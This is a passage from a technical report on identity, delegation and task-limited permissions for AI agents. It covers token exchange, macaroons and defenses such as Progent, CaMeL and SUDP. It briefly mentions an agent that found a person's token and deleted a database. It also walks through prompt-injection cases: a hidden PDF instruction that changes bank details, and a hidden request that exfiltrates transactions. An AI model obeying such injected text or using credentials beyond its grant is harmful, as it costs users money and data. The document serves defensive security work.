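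The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, reviewed the field in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published on October 7, 2025. South was its lead editor. The paper favors explicit delegation over impersonation but does not define its own credential. It finds existing standards adequate for an agent that calls tools within one organization, but identifies gaps when agents work unattended, cross organizational boundaries or pass tasks to other agents.

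Large companies can already identify running software with SPIFFE. The platform that runs a program checks where and how it is running, then issues it a short-lived credential with a name such as `spiffe://example.com/expense-assistant`, so nobody has to store a long-lived key in a file. To cut the program off, an administrator stops the platform from renewing the credential, which often lasts an hour or less. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also maintains OAuth, is drafting related standards, called WIMSE, for software that works across several systems.

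This is good evidence of which program is calling, but it doesn't identify the user. If one server runs the assistant for 5,000 employees, their requests may all carry the same SPIFFE name. The server therefore also needs an OAuth token to show that a particular request is for Alice.

Another IETF draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, puts the employer in charge of connections between applications. Alice already logs in through her company's identity provider. The assistant asks that provider for a signed statement addressed to the expenses service, and the service's authorization server exchanges the statement for an access token. Administrators can see and cancel the connection in one place, whereas Alice might forget a consent screen she clicked months ago. But the statement identifies an application, which may run many agents.

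MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between an agent's application and a tool server. In the November 2025 version, the server must reject any token not issued for it, which stops a token for one tool from working at another. The server also must not forward the client's token to another service, so if the expenses service sits behind an MCP server, that server has to get a separate token for it. However, MCP does not require an actor field in the new token, so if the server uses one service account for everybody, its requests will identify neither Alice nor her assistant. MCP also makes authorization optional, and tool servers on the user's computer usually take their credentials from the local environment.

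#### A product in use: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in 2025 to put agents in Entra, the directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts. A company registers a blueprint, which describes a type of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. An agent identity has no password or key, so the blueprint authenticates and obtains tokens for it. This leaves the company with fewer secrets to protect, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to act as all of its agents.

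Each agent has a human sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose and for deciding when the company no longer needs it. The agent can act with its own permissions or on behalf of a user. When it acts for Alice, she is the token's subject, and Microsoft puts the agent's ID in the field for the client application instead of using `act`. The token identifies both Alice and the agent, but a service written for RFC 8693 must be programmed to read the agent's ID from that field.

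An administrator can disable one agent or a whole blueprint. Services that don't check for cancellations may still accept access tokens that Entra has already issued until those tokens expire, usually after 60 to 90 minutes.

| Design | Who issues the identity | What it is bound to | How to cancel it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | An identity provider; the user authorizes the delegation | One user and one agent | Withdraw the delegation or let it expire | Research proposal |
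| Senarath and Dissanayaka | The service's authorization server | A user and a named agent | Revoke the token or the agent's registration | Draft |
| Identity assertion grant | The employer's identity provider | An employee and an application | Stop issuing statements | Draft |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | The platform that runs the agent | A running program | Stop renewing the credential | SPIFFE in use, WIMSE in draft |
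| MCP | The tool server's authorization server | An application and one tool server | Revoke the token or registration | In use |
| Entra Agent ID | The company's directory | A company, a blueprint and a sponsor | Disable the agent or blueprint | In use |

A company could combine several of these. SPIFFE could establish which program is running, for example, and OAuth could add the user.

### NIST's work on agent identity

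NIST has been trying to turn such combinations into practical advice. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues asked the public what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to bind it to the human who approves an action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper received over 600 formal responses.

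In their August blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those responses, named SPIFFE and OAuth as the base for company agents, and promised a sequel on principles for durable design. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on keeping identity and access tokens away from attackers. Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published the sequel, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on October 27.

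In February, NIST planned to finish the project with a practice guide based on an example system it would build in its laboratories from commercial products. The guide still seems some way off, since the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the laboratory work as a potential project and invites comments on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center, and "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) Until somebody builds and tests the example, it will be hard to tell whether the standards work together as well as their descriptions suggest.

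The initial project also covers only agents inside organizations that control them. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and a shop like Amazon would put most of the agents that visit it in that group.

### From Alice to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. Suppose Alice's assistant gives her receipts to a second agent, the receipt reader, which extracts the amounts and enters them in the expenses service. The credential the receipt reader uses determines whether the service can trace an entry back through both agents to Alice.

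| What the receipt reader sends | What the service can log | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's token | Alice | Both agents |
| The assistant's token | The assistant, for Alice | The receipt reader |
| A token for its own service account | The receipt reader | Alice and the assistant |
| A token from a new exchange | The receipt reader, for Alice, through the assistant | Nobody in the chain |

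The first three are easy to set up, which is why they are common. For the last, the receipt reader goes back to the authorization server with the assistant's token and its own. The server nests one actor inside the other:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipt-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the call, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Under RFC 8693, the expenses service may consider only Alice and the receipt reader when it decides whether to allow the request. The assistant's name is only informational. If the company learns that an attacker controls the assistant, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange, because the expenses service cannot use the nested name to refuse the assistant's work.

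The expenses service also has to trust that server's record of the chain, because neither agent signs its own part. That is reasonable inside one company. If another company runs the service, that company's authorization server may issue a fresh token and drop the earlier names, or keep a name like "receipt-reader" that means nothing outside Alice's company. Including the issuer with each name makes the names meaningful elsewhere, but doesn't prevent the other company's server from dropping them.

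#### Delegation graphs

Nested actors describe a single chain of hand-offs, but real work often branches. The assistant might give twenty receipts to five copies of the receipt reader and have another agent combine the results. A delegation graph keeps a separate record of each hand-off, with the sender, the recipient, the task and a link to the previous hand-off. If each sender signs its record, nobody further along can remove a name without being detected.

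An investigator could trace the graph backward from the changed bank account to Alice, or forward from a compromised agent to everything it passed on. But somebody has to store the graph, and every agent has to report to it. Companies that share one would also learn which suppliers and software the others use.

Neither method identifies the person behind a prompt injection. Suppose one receipt is a PDF containing a hidden instruction for the reader to change Alice's bank details. The reader does so, and the graph shows an unbroken line of authority from Alice to the change. The PDF's author is not in the graph, because nobody delegated anything to him. Finding him requires a record of what each agent read. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and data sources as a separate area of work from delegation.

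#### Canceling a chain

Alice notices the change at 10:00 and withdraws the assistant's permission. This may not stop the receipt reader, because a token exchange under RFC 8693 creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. A server can add such a link, but the standard doesn't require it.

If the receipt reader got a one-hour token at 9:59, that token could work until 10:59. At 10:58 the receipt reader might exchange it for another one-hour token, extending its access to 11:58. An authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the original, or by checking before each exchange that Alice's permission is still in effect. Neither measure ends the 9:59 token early. To do that, the expenses service has to either check each token it receives with the authorization server, which delays every request, or subscribe to cancellation notices.

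With a delegation graph, the company could find and cancel every token that descends from the assistant's, while leaving Alice's other agents alone. The method misses any step taken with credentials outside the graph. If the receipt reader used its service account for one step, for example, the company would have to look for that step by hand.

### Services that ignore the actor

An actor field has no effect at a service that doesn't read it. The standard for this type of token requires software to ignore fields it doesn't understand, unless an application's own rules require otherwise. This lets developers add fields without breaking older systems, but an older expenses service can also accept the second token, ignore the assistant's name, and log the change as Alice's.

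The authorization server can still limit the assistant's access even if the service never checks the actor. The token request identifies the assistant, so the server can issue a narrower scope than Alice would get, and the service will enforce that scope. The server can also record a unique ID for every token. If the service logs that ID too, an investigator can match the two logs to identify the actor.

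A company can instead give the agent a full user account, which almost any service will recognize. Entra offers such accounts for agents that need a mailbox or have to use software that accepts only user accounts. The agent's name appears in every log, but Alice's may not, so the company has to keep its own record of who asked the agent to do what. A user account suits an agent that works for a whole department better than an assistant that works for one person.

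### What a name can and cannot prevent

A correctly identified agent can still do damage. If PocketOS's agent had carried its own name, Railway's log would have shown more precisely what deleted the database, but the deletion would still have happened. Several readers made this point in comments on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

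That is true, but a system can apply different rules to agents only if it can recognize them. Railway could have delayed deletions by agents while letting deployment scripts delete at once. Replit could have made its database read-only for the agent during the code freeze without locking out Lemkin. Yue might have been able to cancel the agent's access to her mailbox and still use gog herself.

Linking the agent to its user also helps enforce the two-person rule at AWS. If a token names both Alice and Kiro, the review system can treat them as one party and not count Alice as the second person for work she requested.

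All these rules fail if the agent finds and uses a person's credential, as PocketOS's agent did with Crane's token. NIST warns that agents may look for such orphaned credentials even when their own permissions are strict.

### When is it still the same agent?

An employee keeps her identity when she learns something new, and colleagues can usually predict how she will behave next week. An agent's name may refer to something much less stable. Fifty copies of the receipt reader can run at once, each with different text in its context. The model provider can replace the language model overnight, or a developer can edit the agent's instructions. The name stays the same, although the new version might make mistakes that the version Alice's company approved did not.

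SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, told NIST that an agent should have a lasting identity tied to its organization, hardware and software, and short-lived permissions for particular tasks. The lasting identity lets a company audit what the receipt reader did all year. SpruceID also wants every chain of delegation to lead back to a legally responsible person, who remains responsible when the model changes.

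The company can distinguish the copies by giving each run its own number. The log would then show that run 31 of the receipt reader changed the bank account, and an administrator could stop that run without stopping the other 49. Entra separates blueprints from individual agent identities, so the company can do something similar there by creating an identity for each copy.

Updates are harder to handle for an agent than for a fixed program. Engineers can compute a fingerprint of a fixed program's code and run only code that matches it. They can also fingerprint an agent's instructions and tools, but if its model runs on another company's servers, they depend on that company to report every change. Under a strict rule, the agent would lose its permissions after each update until somebody tested it again. That seems worthwhile for an agent that can pay refunds, but excessive for one that only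 reads receipts. In either case, the version number identifies the system that acted but doesn't show whether it was safe to trust.

### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST holds that the established standards are the foundation and that many company uses need only existing methods of delegation. A company can already issue short-lived tokens that work at a single service, tie them to a key, and name the acting party in them. On this view, the problem is mostly that companies have not done so. The OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise told NIST of a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what organizations have put in place.

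Some people who sent comments to NIST disagree. One, from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including its staff, servers and handling of keys. A service that accepts the agent has to trust all of these without being able to check them. When agents from several organizations work together, the risks add up. Hushmesh therefore wants a new foundation that connects agents, people, organizations and permissions through cryptographic links that others can verify.

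The description of the problem is accurate, since the outside service in the expenses example has to trust whatever Alice's authorization server records about the chain. But companies already accept that risk when they let a partner's employees log in through the partner's identity provider. A badly run organization's signature would also still be valid. Another commenter rejects extending present systems because agents are probabilistic and permissions cannot control their actions. This is a reason to add safeguards, since a new way of naming agents would not make them more predictable either.

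The case for extending existing standards is strong for agents that stay inside one company, and Entra Agent ID shows that a vendor can build such a system now. The case is weaker for consumers and for chains that cross between companies, where the receiving company may discard the names. Two industry coalitions told NIST that online services need to distinguish people, authorized agents and malicious bots, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Current bot detection mostly tries to block automation and cannot confirm that a customer sent the agent.

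The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep giving agents their own passwords until a secure method is just as easy.

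## Proposal: credentials limited to one task

A service can identify the caller from a token that names both Alice and her assistant, but the assistant can still do anything the token's scope covers. Several designs are meant to limit the permission to little more than one task.

Suppose Alice runs a small company and asks an agent to pay this week's invoice from Northgate Printing. She remembers that it is for about €480 and due by Friday, December 11.

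### From a scope to a structured request

With ordinary OAuth, the bank might offer the agent this scope:

`payments.write`

In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that OAuth grants permission to make transfers in general, even when a user's task implies only a specific one. If Alice asks an agent to send Bob $100, the OAuth scope covers every payment she could make.

An extension to OAuth, also known as RFC 9396, lets the agent ask for less. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a structured description of the permission. For the invoice, it could contain:

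```json
[{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "creditorName": "Northgate Printing",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" },
  "validUntil": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
}]
```

The bank asks Alice to approve these details and attaches them to the token. When the agent tries to pay, the bank's payment system checks the payment against the approved details.

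The `type` determines which other fields the request may contain, and each API defines its own types. The payment example in the standard has a payee and an exact amount. The maximum and the deadline above would work only if Alice's bank had defined fields for them. Otherwise the bank would have to reject the request, because the standard forbids unknown fields. Rejecting the request is safer than silently ignoring the field, as an older service can do with the actor field.

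| What the agent tries to pay | `payments.write` | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| €480 to Northgate | Allowed | Allowed |
| €4,800 to Northgate, after misreading the invoice | Allowed | Refused |
| €500 to Northgate | Allowed | Allowed, though it is €20 too much |
| €480 to a stranger's account | Allowed | Refused |
| €480 to Northgate a second time | Allowed | Allowed, unless the bank keeps a record |

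The structured request helps only if its limits reach the system that moves the money. Zhou and Zhang describe how those limits can be lost before they reach it. In their example, a user approves sending one summary to one recipient, and the software records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential properly but can't enforce the limits because the credential doesn't include them. Chen and colleagues find that OAuth has no common way to tie limits a user approved earlier to the action an agent takes later.

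### Why the bank has to count

The second payment passes because, like the first, it goes to the right payee, is below the maximum amount, and uses a token that is valid until Friday. The token doesn't change when the agent uses it, so the bank has to record the first payment in order to refuse the second. The example token in RFC 9396 includes a transaction ID, but only for tracing the payment through the bank's systems.

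The simplest record is a list of used tokens, which makes each token good for one payment. This causes trouble when the connection fails after the agent sends a payment. Without an answer, the agent can't tell whether the bank paid Northgate, so it has reason to try again.

Payment systems usually handle this with an identifier that stays the same for every attempt, so the bank recognizes a repeat. A fixed program can be written to reuse the identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan after a timeout. It might split the bill into two payments of €240 or switch to a different tool. The new attempts would then not match the old identifier.

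A running total is more robust. The bank reserves €480 of the €500 that Alice approved before it sends any money. If the outcome is unclear, the €480 stays reserved, and a new payment of €240 fails because only €20 is left. The bank has to check the balance and reserve the money in one step, or two agents could both claim the same €480. If the agent pays by card through another company, that payment isn't counted unless both companies share the record.

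### Macaroons

Alice's agent may hand the payment to a sub-agent and give it narrower permissions than its own, which is called attenuation. One way to do this is with macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them.

Macaroons depend on a function *H* that takes a key and a piece of text and returns a number that looks random. Anyone with the key can compute the number quickly, but nobody can work backward from the number to the key. The bank has a secret key *k* and starts a chain:

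- *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, "token 7102")
- *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "payee is Northgate Printing")
- *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "total at most €500")

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The bank gives the agent the token's number, the two restrictions and *s*₂, but not *k*, *s*₀ or *s*₁.

The agent reads the invoice and wants the sub-agent to pay at most €480 by Wednesday. It continues the chain without contacting the bank:

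- *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, "total at most €480")
- *s*₄ = *H*(*s*₃, "before Wednesday 17:00")

The sub-agent receives the token's number, all four restrictions and *s*₄. When the sub-agent requests the payment, the bank repeats the whole computation from *k* and checks that the result is *s*₄. Then it checks that the payment meets every restriction.

To drop the Wednesday deadline, the sub-agent would have to present *s*₃, the key that produced *s*₄, but it can't recover *s*₃ from *s*₄. If it changes €480 to €4,800 in the list, the bank's computation gives a different result and the bank rejects the token. It can add "total at most €10,000", but the other limits still apply.

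With structured requests, a server has to compare a sub-agent's request with the original to tell whether it is narrower. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that there is no standard way to do this, because each API gives the fields its own meaning. With macaroons, the server can skip this comparison because every added restriction can only shrink the permission.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a sub-agent that can read the agent's files may find *s*₂ there and use the wider version. If the agent gives copies to two sub-agents, each can stay within €480 while together they pay €960, unless the bank keeps one total for token 7102. Somebody also has to choose sensible restrictions. CAPMAS, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses macaroons for agents but picks the permissions by interpreting the task. The mathematics guarantees that a sub-agent can't exceed its grant, but not that the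 grant suits the job.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Many services accept neither macaroons nor structured requests. Gmail, for example, has only scopes. A company can still impose narrower limits by putting an intermediary between the agent and the service. The intermediary keeps the real credential, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with the intermediary. When the agent asks to pay Northgate, the intermediary checks the request, replaces the substitute with the real credential and sends the request to the service.

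If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a place, the agent could not have found the token on disk. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever its reasoning. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials, a weaker measure because an agent can still misuse them until they expire.

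The intermediary now holds everything an attacker would want, so the company has to protect it well. It also becomes a confused deputy if it makes whatever call the agent requests. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent can see but don't, by default, authorize each call. An agent with a payment tool could then use it for any payment. SUDP, another system Zhou and Zhang describe, is stricter. The user approves a description of one operation, and the custodian of the secret carries out only an operation that matches it.

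*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines an intermediary with a method for choosing OAuth scopes. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls. MiniScope gives each scope a weight that rises with the number of calls it permits, then looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. The choice is not obvious because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes. Ordinary optimization software solves the problem, and the user can allow the resulting scopes once, for the session or always.

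The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its choices with those of five language models that saw the same plans. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest permissions in 70–83% of cases, and the open models Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 20–34%. The three stronger models mostly erred by granting too much. MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower. Asking GPT 5 to choose the permissions cost about six cents a request for tasks across several applications.

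The method was also applied to real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that permit 50 calls, although its tools needed only 32. The extra calls included ones that change and delete mail. The researchers found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connections they examined.

Counting calls is a crude measure of danger, since a scope that permits three kinds of deletion would be rated less dangerous than one that permits ten kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. There may also be several smallest sets of scopes, none of which contains another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their answer is unique. The experiments show that MiniScope picks narrow scopes with little overhead, but not how much harm it prevents, because they include no attacks and don't measure how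 many tasks the agent completed. MiniScope would do little in the invoice example, because the narrowest scope at Alice's bank is still `payments.write`.

### When the agent doesn't yet know whom to pay

The structured request contained Northgate's account number, but Alice didn't mention one. If the number is only in the invoice, the agent has to read its mail before anyone can write the permission. By then it has also read text from strangers, and one of them may have sent a forged invoice.

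The main difficulty with task-limited credentials is deciding when to set the limit. If it is set before the agent starts, hostile text can't affect it, but it may leave out something the task needs. Setting it later can make it more exact, but an attacker may have influenced it by then.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. Alice first lets the agent read mail from Northgate, and the agent asks for permission to pay once it knows what the payment involves. They also distinguish between filling in a detail and extending a grant. If Alice has approved a payment to Northgate, the account number can come from her company's supplier list. If an invoice includes a notice that Northgate has changed banks, following it would send the money to a new destination, so the change should need approval from somebody entitled to give it.

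Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, automate much of this. In the version from May 2026, a language model writes the policy, and ordinary code controls how the policy can change. Alice's payment would go roughly like this:

1. Before the agent reads any mail, the model sees Alice's request and the list of tools. It writes rules that allow the agent to search for the invoice. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.
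2. The agent finds the invoice. The model proposes a rule that allows `send_money` to the account on it, for at most €480.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. Here it would, so the change needs approval.
4. If the model proposes a change that only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically.
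5. Progent compares the name and arguments of each call with the current rules before the tool runs.

Even if the model is fooled, it can't widen the policy without approval. That guarantee depends on the approver, which may be a person or a setting that automatically approves every request.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with prompt injections in the material the agent reads. The first, AgentDojo, covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and the second, ASB, has ten other scenarios. OpenAI's gpt-4o wrote the policies in all the tests below.

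| Test | Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | gpt-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | claude-sonnet-4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | gpt-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Without an attack, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, or slightly fewer with some models, and under attack they completed more. All these models date from 2024 or 2025. The two lower rows for AgentDojo suggest that Progent has fewer attacks to stop when the model itself is more resistant.

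The results are impressive partly because Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy provided most of the protection. When the researchers switched off all updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with gpt-4o. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to check.

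In March 2026, before this version, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile text in a tool's result might loosen Progent's policy during an update. The solver now detects such a change, but an approver can still accept it. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update step, again with automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only marginally.

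The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, a gap that matters a great deal for invoices. They argued that an attacker who controls the source could change the information in it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason to leave the attacks out of a test of permissions, but a forged invoice works the same way. If the forgery looks right and Alice approves the account number on it, Progent will let the agent pay the forger.

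Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues point out that people paste text from elsewhere into their requests. If Alice copies the whole invoice into hers, the model reads the forger's text before it writes the first rule.

### Who should write the policy

People can write the rules themselves. Shi and colleagues found that rules based on human knowledge of which tools to trust reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero. Writing rules by hand suits a task that a company repeats every week with the same suppliers, but it is too much work for one unusual request. Whoever writes the rules also has to anticipate what the agent will need.

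*AC4A* divides this work between developers and users. Each permission combines a resource and an action, such as reading the June 2026 calendar. The application's developer writes a function that works out which permissions each call needs. The user grants permissions on a dashboard, and AC4A blocks any call those permissions don't cover. It can also hide parts of a web page before the agent sees it, which helps with websites that have no suitable API. AC4A did this for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement.

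The researchers demonstrated AC4A with GPT-5.4-mini on a flight booking that involved a calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June in the calendar could not read July, and permission to book one flight did not let it read the credit card. The researchers chose these requests to see them blocked. They ran no benchmark, so there are no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed.

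The rules for web pages also need constant upkeep. When a site changes its layout, rules written by an outside developer may stop matching. AC4A leaves visible any element that no rule mentions, so a forgotten rule gives the agent access. Progent instead denies access when a rule is missing.

This is how the three systems would probably treat Alice's payment if her bank offered only the broad scope:

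| What the agent tries | MiniScope | Progent | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 instead of €480 | Allows it | Blocks it, if a rule limits the amount | Allows it, because permissions can't yet compare amounts |
| €480 to a stranger | Allows it | Blocks it, unless an approved rule includes that account | Blocks it, if the developer made each payee a separate resource |
| The same payment twice | Allows it, unless Alice chose "Allow once" | Allows it, unless an update removes the rule after the first payment | Allows it until someone removes the permission |

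A model can write a policy for an unforeseen task, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the policy will often be too permissive, and more so when several applications are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended. One precaution is to set an upper limit on permissions early. In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts the permissions for the whole task before seeing any of the project's files. Sub-agents then get their permissions from within that limit. The agent gets stuck if the predicted limit is too low, while a limit that is too high gives less protection.

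The remaining approach is to start with a narrow policy and widen it on request. MCP recommends this for scopes. It is harder to do with structured requests, because RFC 9396 lets a bank list the types it supports but defines no standard way for an agent to look up what a request of each type should contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that services publish descriptions of their types and that refusals include directions for what to request instead. An agent could then recover from a refusal without guessing.

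But an attacker can trigger a request for more permission as easily as a real need can, so someone or something has to judge each request. AC4A has a mode (YOLO) in which a model invents the missing permission and grants it at once. AC4A describes this mode as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves. Progent can be set to refuse every expansion, which gave the best protection of its fully automatic settings. With that setting, Alice's agent would find the invoice but be unable to pay it.

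Researchers don't yet measure these trade-offs the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks. Zhou and Zhang would also count harmful actions that the permissions still allow, even if no agent took them during the test. A very broad policy could have a 1% attack rate only because the attacks happened not to exploit it.

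### A permitted read, then a permitted send

Suppose all the limits on the payment work, and the agent also has two other reasonable permissions. It may read the company's bank transactions to check that nobody has already paid the invoice, and it may email a receipt to Northgate.

The PDF from Northgate contains a hidden request for the last three months of transactions "for reconciliation". The agent reads the transactions and includes them in the receipt it sends. It has permission to read transactions and to send receipts, so a system that checks each call separately allows both. The payment could also carry some of the data, because bank transfers have a free-text reference field.

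Limiting the agent to one recipient helps, since it can then send the data only to Northgate, but Northgate shouldn't have the data either. Noyan proposes prohibiting certain combinations of permissions, so that an agent that can read confidential records can't also send messages outside the company. This is simple to enforce, but it would also stop the agent from sending a harmless receipt.

Information-flow control is more precise because it follows the data. Software attaches labels to each piece of information when the agent obtains it:

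- The transactions get a label that only Alice's company may receive them.
- The invoice gets a label that its text comes from outside and isn't trustworthy.
- Anything the agent derives from them inherits their labels. A receipt that quotes the transactions is therefore confidential too.

Before the email is sent, ordinary code compares its labels with the recipient. The email contains confidential data and Northgate is outside the company, so the code blocks it. The code would allow a receipt made only from the invoice number and the amount. The second label protects the payment by letting text from an untrusted source supply the amount, within Alice's limit, but not choose the account.

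Labels are hard to track through a language model. A model that has read both the invoice and the transactions may use either in any sentence it writes, so a cautious system has to put both labels on everything the model produces afterward, and soon the agent can't send anything. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, avoids this by separating the planning from the data. One model writes a small program from Alice's request alone, which might find the invoice, extract the amount, pay it and send a receipt. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on which sources, and a second model with no tools extracts the amount. The invoice can still contain a false amount, but its text can't add a step that reads the transactions.

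Fides, which Zhou and Zhang also discuss, keeps the usual loop in which the agent chooses one action at a time. It attaches secrecy and trustworthiness labels throughout, and can hide untrusted material from the model until the model needs to inspect it.

The 2025 CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. Developers have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter, while Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. Somebody also has to label every source, and a wrong label either exposes data or blocks work. Because CaMeL plans in advance, it works poorly when the next steps depend on what a document says, as they do in many tasks people want agents for.

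Some tasks also need exceptions. If Northgate legitimately asks for proof of an earlier payment, the company has to send it the record of that transaction. This is called declassification in information-flow systems, and a policy has to specify who may authorize it. Newer designs are meant to need it less often. Prudentia takes the labels into account while the agent is still planning, so the agent can choose steps that comply with them. For the invoice, the agent could ask the bank only whether a payment to Northgate already exists, without reading any transactions.

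## Proposal: confirmation before an action takes effect

Task-limited credentials still leave some decisions to people. Progent may ask Alice before it widens a policy, and somebody has to authorize each exception to a rule about confidential data. Many agents ask much more often, pausing for a person's approval before every action that could do harm. This protects the person only if the request shows what the agent is about to do and the person reads it.

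### What the developer has to decide

Suppose Alice's agent is ready to pay the €480 invoice from Northgate Printing. Its developer must decide which actions trigger a request for confirmation. The agent could ask before every tool call or only before payments, but a rule that covers one way of taking an action may miss another. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

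The developer also has to decide what Alice sees. The request might read "Pay the printing invoice?" or show the amount and the account number. If the model writes the description, any mistake it has made can appear there too. It is safer for ordinary code to copy the details from the call.

Her approval could cover this payment, every payment to Northgate, or all payments from now on. Broader approvals interrupt her less often but apply to payments she hasn't seen. They can also be hard to withdraw. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to take the permission back from that session. Even approval for a single action can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change.

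Finally, something has to make sure that the payment Alice approved is the one the bank receives.

### Approving a summary or an exact operation

Suppose the request reads "The agent wants to pay the printing invoice. Allow?" Alice taps "Allow", and the software lets the agent's next payment through. If the agent has misread the invoice and sends €4,800, the software allows that payment too, because the request she approved didn't specify an amount.

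*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ties the approval to one exact operation. The agent can only propose payments to the custodian, a separate program that holds Alice's bank credential.

1. The agent proposes an operation *o*: pay €480.00 to the account ending in 8603, once, before Friday at 17:00.
2. The custodian generates a random number *r*, which it will accept only once, and sends *o* and *r* to Alice's phone.
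3. An app that the agent can't control shows her every field of *o*. She approves with a passkey, a login key stored on the phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint.
4. The phone computes *b* = *H*(*r*, *H*(*o*)) and signs *b*. Here *H* is a hash function, which needs no key and turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the text changes the fingerprint. (The full protocol also adds a fixed label.)
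5. The phone sends the custodian the signed approval and a key for unlocking the bank credential.
6. The custodian checks the deadline and that nobody has used *r* before. It recomputes *b* from the operation it received and checks the signature against the result. If they match, it unlocks the credential and makes the payment.

| What the agent tries after Alice approves | Approval of the summary | Approval of the exact operation |
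|---|---|---|
| €480 to the account on the screen | Allowed | Allowed |
| €4,800 to the same account | Allowed | Refused, because the fingerprint differs |
| €480 to another account | Allowed | Refused, because the fingerprint differs |
| The same payment again | Allowed, if the approval is still open | Refused, because she approved one payment |

Alice can also sign a standing approval for low-risk operations, such as reading her inbox until Friday. In a test with a simulated passkey, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, not counting the time a person takes to decide.

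The description has to include everything that matters, even the payment's free-text reference. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the screen shows it correctly and the user approves. Like Progent, SUDP can't protect Alice from a convincing forged invoice.

### When the exact details look harmless

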